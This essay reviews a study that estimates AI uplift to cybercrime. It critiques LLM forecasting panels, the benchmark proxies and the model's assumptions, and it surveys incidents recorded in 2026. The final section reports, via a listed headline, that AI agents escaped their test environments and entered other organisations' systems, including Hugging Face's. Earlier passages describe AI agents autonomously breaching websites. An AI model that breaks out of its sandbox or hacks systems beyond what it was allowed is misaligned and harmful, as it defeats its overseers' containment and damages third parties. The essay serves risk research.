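Nobody can observe the true values of most quantities in a risk model, so researchers tested a panel's estimates on quantities with known values. They took the published scores of AI agents on three hacking benchmarks, hid one score at a time, and asked the panel to estimate it from the other scores and a description of the agent. The correlation between estimates and true scores was between 0.87 and 0.95, where 1 is the maximum. The estimates were also mostly close to the true scores, which correlation alone doesn't show, because a panel that put every score 20 points too high would still have a correlation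 of 1.

The panels did better than simple averages, but on two of the benchmarks this was almost guaranteed, because estimating each agent's score as the average of the others' reverses their order. If three agents score 10, 20 and 60, for example, the estimates are 40, 35 and 15. The third benchmark, BountyBench, allowed a fairer comparison. The average score for the same type of task had a correlation of 0.79 there, while the panels reached 0.92 and 0.94.

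Lorenz and Fritz also withheld the names and descriptions of the agents and benchmarks. On Cybench, a 2024 benchmark, this reduced the correlation from above 0.85 to around zero or below. They took the drop as evidence that the models were reasoning from the information they received and not remembering published scores, but memory would produce the same pattern, because a model can't recall an agent's score without knowing which agent the question is about. The other two benchmarks are better evidence of reasoning, because their results came out after the models' training data ended and the correlations were still above 0.9.

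Finally, they compared panels of language models with two human panels from an earlier SaferAI study, which had estimated how likely an attacker was to develop working malware with an AI system's help. The human panels differed from each other by 16.6 percentage points on average. A panel run on GPT-5.1 differed from one human panel by 5.0 points, so it must have differed from the other by at least 11.6. A panel run on Claude Opus 4.1 differed from that same first human panel by 12.8 points. Since nobody knows which human panel was closer to the truth, agreement with one of them is weak evidence of accuracy.

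Giving the simulated experts different roles also made little difference. When Lorenz and Fritz gave all five the same "superforecaster" role, the averages changed by only two or three points. Five simulated experts should therefore not count as five independent opinions.

All of these tests used percentages. In the SaferAI study, the simulated experts' estimates of probabilities were already close to people's, and the differences were mainly in estimates of quantities. *Scalable Delphi* therefore gives some support for using language models to estimate the chance that a step succeeds, but little for using them to estimate how many criminals will try.

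### Benchmark scores in place of real attacks

Murray and colleagues measured AI ability with two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench uses real software flaws that companies had paid rewards for. Experts had to imagine an AI system that could solve a particular task and every easier one.

Real systems don't solve tasks in order of difficulty. The best agent on BountyBench had solved five tasks, which the analysts ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty out of 47. These ranks add up to 113, and the ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so the analysts treated the agent as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks, although it had solved only two of them. The experts were also told to assume that the agent couldn't solve the three harder tasks it had solved. Nobody knows whether these two errors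 cancel out.

Neither benchmark tests deception or persuasion. The estimate of whether a victim will pay a ransom depends on Cybench because some of that benchmark's tasks involve cryptography, a link the study calls less than ideal. The lack of a suitable benchmark is a particular problem for amateur phishing, where the attacker has to deceive someone and the study found the largest uplift.

The scores in the study are also out of date. Its Cybench score was 55%, from Claude Sonnet 4.5, but in early 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 solved nearly all the Cybench tasks when it could make repeated attempts. This would change the estimate for the ransomware scenario very little, since moving only the factors tied to Cybench to their highest level raises the yearly harm in the table from $260 million to about $280 million. The BountyBench score was 12.5%, from an older OpenAI model,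 and the public ranking had no results for newer ones. Moving only the factors tied to BountyBench to their highest level raises the yearly harm to about $540 million, because they include the number of attackers and the number of attempts. The study acknowledges that it probably underestimated the best AI available even in 2025.

### Steps that fail and defenders who respond

The rule that every step must succeed leaves out attacks that partly succeed. In the ransomware scenario, the last step, encrypting the files, fails 20% of the time. By then the attackers have copied the data and can threaten to publish it. The baseline implies 128 complete attacks a year and about 32 that fail at encryption, and the model counts no harm from those that fail.

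An attacker may also have more than one way to complete a step. If two independent methods each work 80% of the time and he can try both, the step succeeds 96% of the time. The analysts sometimes allow for this by combining alternative methods within a step. In other cases, they ask the expert for one probability that covers every use of that type of step during the attack. This simplifies the calculation but makes the probability harder to judge.

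The model assumes that defences stay the same when attackers gain access to AI. Murray and colleagues justify this by arguing that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders. That may be true for a while, but the omission can affect the result more than anything else in the calculation. In the example with five steps, AI raised the chance of success from 33% to 59%. If defenders then cut the chance of success at just one step from 90% to 50%, the overall chance falls back to 33%. Attackers would look for a way around that step, which the model also leaves out.

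In the models, the number of attackers in one scenario also has no effect on the number in another. The analysts modelled small and large targets separately to see whether AI would help attackers move up to larger ones. They found no clear sign of this for ransomware and mixed results for electricity companies. But if groups that now attack small firms turn to large ones, the small-firm scenario should lose attackers as the large-firm scenario gains them. Adding up the scenarios would count those groups twice.

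Finally, the model assumes that every attacker in a scenario has full use of the AI system. If safeguards kept half of the attackers from using it, the extra harm would fall by roughly half.

### Recorded attacks in 2026

In the method paper, Murray and colleagues propose a simple check: if a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and recorded harm doesn't change, the analysts should review the model. This would detect a very large error in a broad estimate, but not an error in the ransomware scenario. An increase from $104 million to $260 million would be less than 1% of the American cybercrime losses that the FBI recorded, and far smaller than the latest yearly rise in that total. A useful check would need a count of ransomware attacks that began with a software flaw and hit firms of this size.

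There are now counts of attacks that involve AI. The security specialist Daniel Miessler runs *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a website that had collected 289 published cases by 17 November:

| Year | Reported attacks involving AI | AI carried out attack work itself |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | Not given |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 (16%) |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 (45%) |

The website classes the evidence as confirmed in 146 cases, strong in 110 and suspected in 33. Only 57 cases have two or more independent publishers. Some of the growth may come from investigators looking harder for AI and journalists writing about it more often. Greater attention explains the change in the last column less easily, because it should also turn up more cases in which AI only assisted a person. Attention could still explain part of that change if autonomous attacks are more newsworthy. *Who's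 Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* (Miessler, 2026) also lists 154 freely available toolkits for running AI agents as hackers, and 26 groups had used 14 of them in real attacks.

These counts measure the use of AI, not uplift. Suppose criminals carry out 1,000 ransomware attacks one year without AI and 1,000 the next, 840 of them with AI. If the attacks succeed as often and do as much harm as before, there has been no uplift. So we can't test the SaferAI estimates against the figure in CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds*. The same is true of the security company CrowdStrike's finding that AI-enabled attacks nearly doubled in a year, reported in Palmer (2026), *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly, Warns CrowdStrike*. The survey in Palmer (2026), *Two-Thirds of Ransomware Victims Say AI Boosted Attack Effectiveness*, can't be used either, because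 victims don't know how the same attackers would have done without AI.

*INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware Affiliates Expose 8,257 AI Messages* (Ahmed, 2026) describes the closest match to the ransomware scenario. The security company SOCRadar found seven exposed servers linked to affiliates of two ransomware organisations, with AI chats stored alongside stolen passwords and ransomware. Affiliates like those in the scenario were therefore using AI by October 2026. An analyst with access to the chats could compare the steps where affiliates asked AI for help with the steps where the simulated experts expected AI to matter.

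Other cases raise doubts about the estimated number of attempts. In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts expected AI to raise this number only from 200 to 215 a year, and it was not the largest source of change in any of the nine scenarios. They argued that more attacks would require more equipment and increase the risk of arrest. But *'It's Not Script Kiddie Stuff'* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that one hacker used AI agents to breach more than 100 company websites. *Taiwan-Based Hacker Used BOSSAI AI Agents to Steal Taipei Emergency Dispatch Records* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes another who took dispatch records in Taipei and collected data from organisations in three countries. *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a third campaign, which used 44 agents against targets in Japan.

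In the baseline, a group of ten completes about 13 ransomware attacks a year, so one person breaching 100 websites is striking. But breaching a website is only the start of a ransomware attack, and journalists choose the most remarkable cases. These reports are a good reason to ask experts again about the number of attempts, but they aren't enough to estimate a new average.

Insurance claims provide some evidence about phishing. In the study, the scenario with the largest uplift is an amateur who gets into a firm's email and redirects a payment. The rise in such claims at Travelers is consistent with this, but the claims don't show how much of the rise was due to AI or whether amateurs were responsible.

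### Attacks with no baseline

Murray and colleagues favoured scenarios that had been common in the past, which gave them data for the baseline. Many of the attacks reported in 2026 match such scenarios, since they are familiar crimes that criminals now commit with AI. For example, *Cyber researchers issue warning over 'hybrid AI' ransomware capabilities* (Woollacott, November 2026) reported AI-automated attacks on schools by an established ransomware group.

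The method works poorly for attacks that nobody has tried. If no amateur has ever attacked the control system of a uranium plant, the baseline number of attackers is zero, and multiplying zero by any uplift still gives zero. The experts would have to estimate the number of attackers directly. The study acknowledges this, and says that an attack nobody has thought of would need a different method.

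According to a headline listed by *Threat Report*, AI agents also left their test environments in 2026 and entered other organisations' systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. None of the nine scenarios includes this kind of attacker, and modelling one would require redefining the four factors. The number of attackers might become the number of test runs, and the attempts per attacker might become the share of runs in which an agent tries to get out. AI companies could measure both from their own records, which would give analysts better data on these attackers than they have on ransomware groups.
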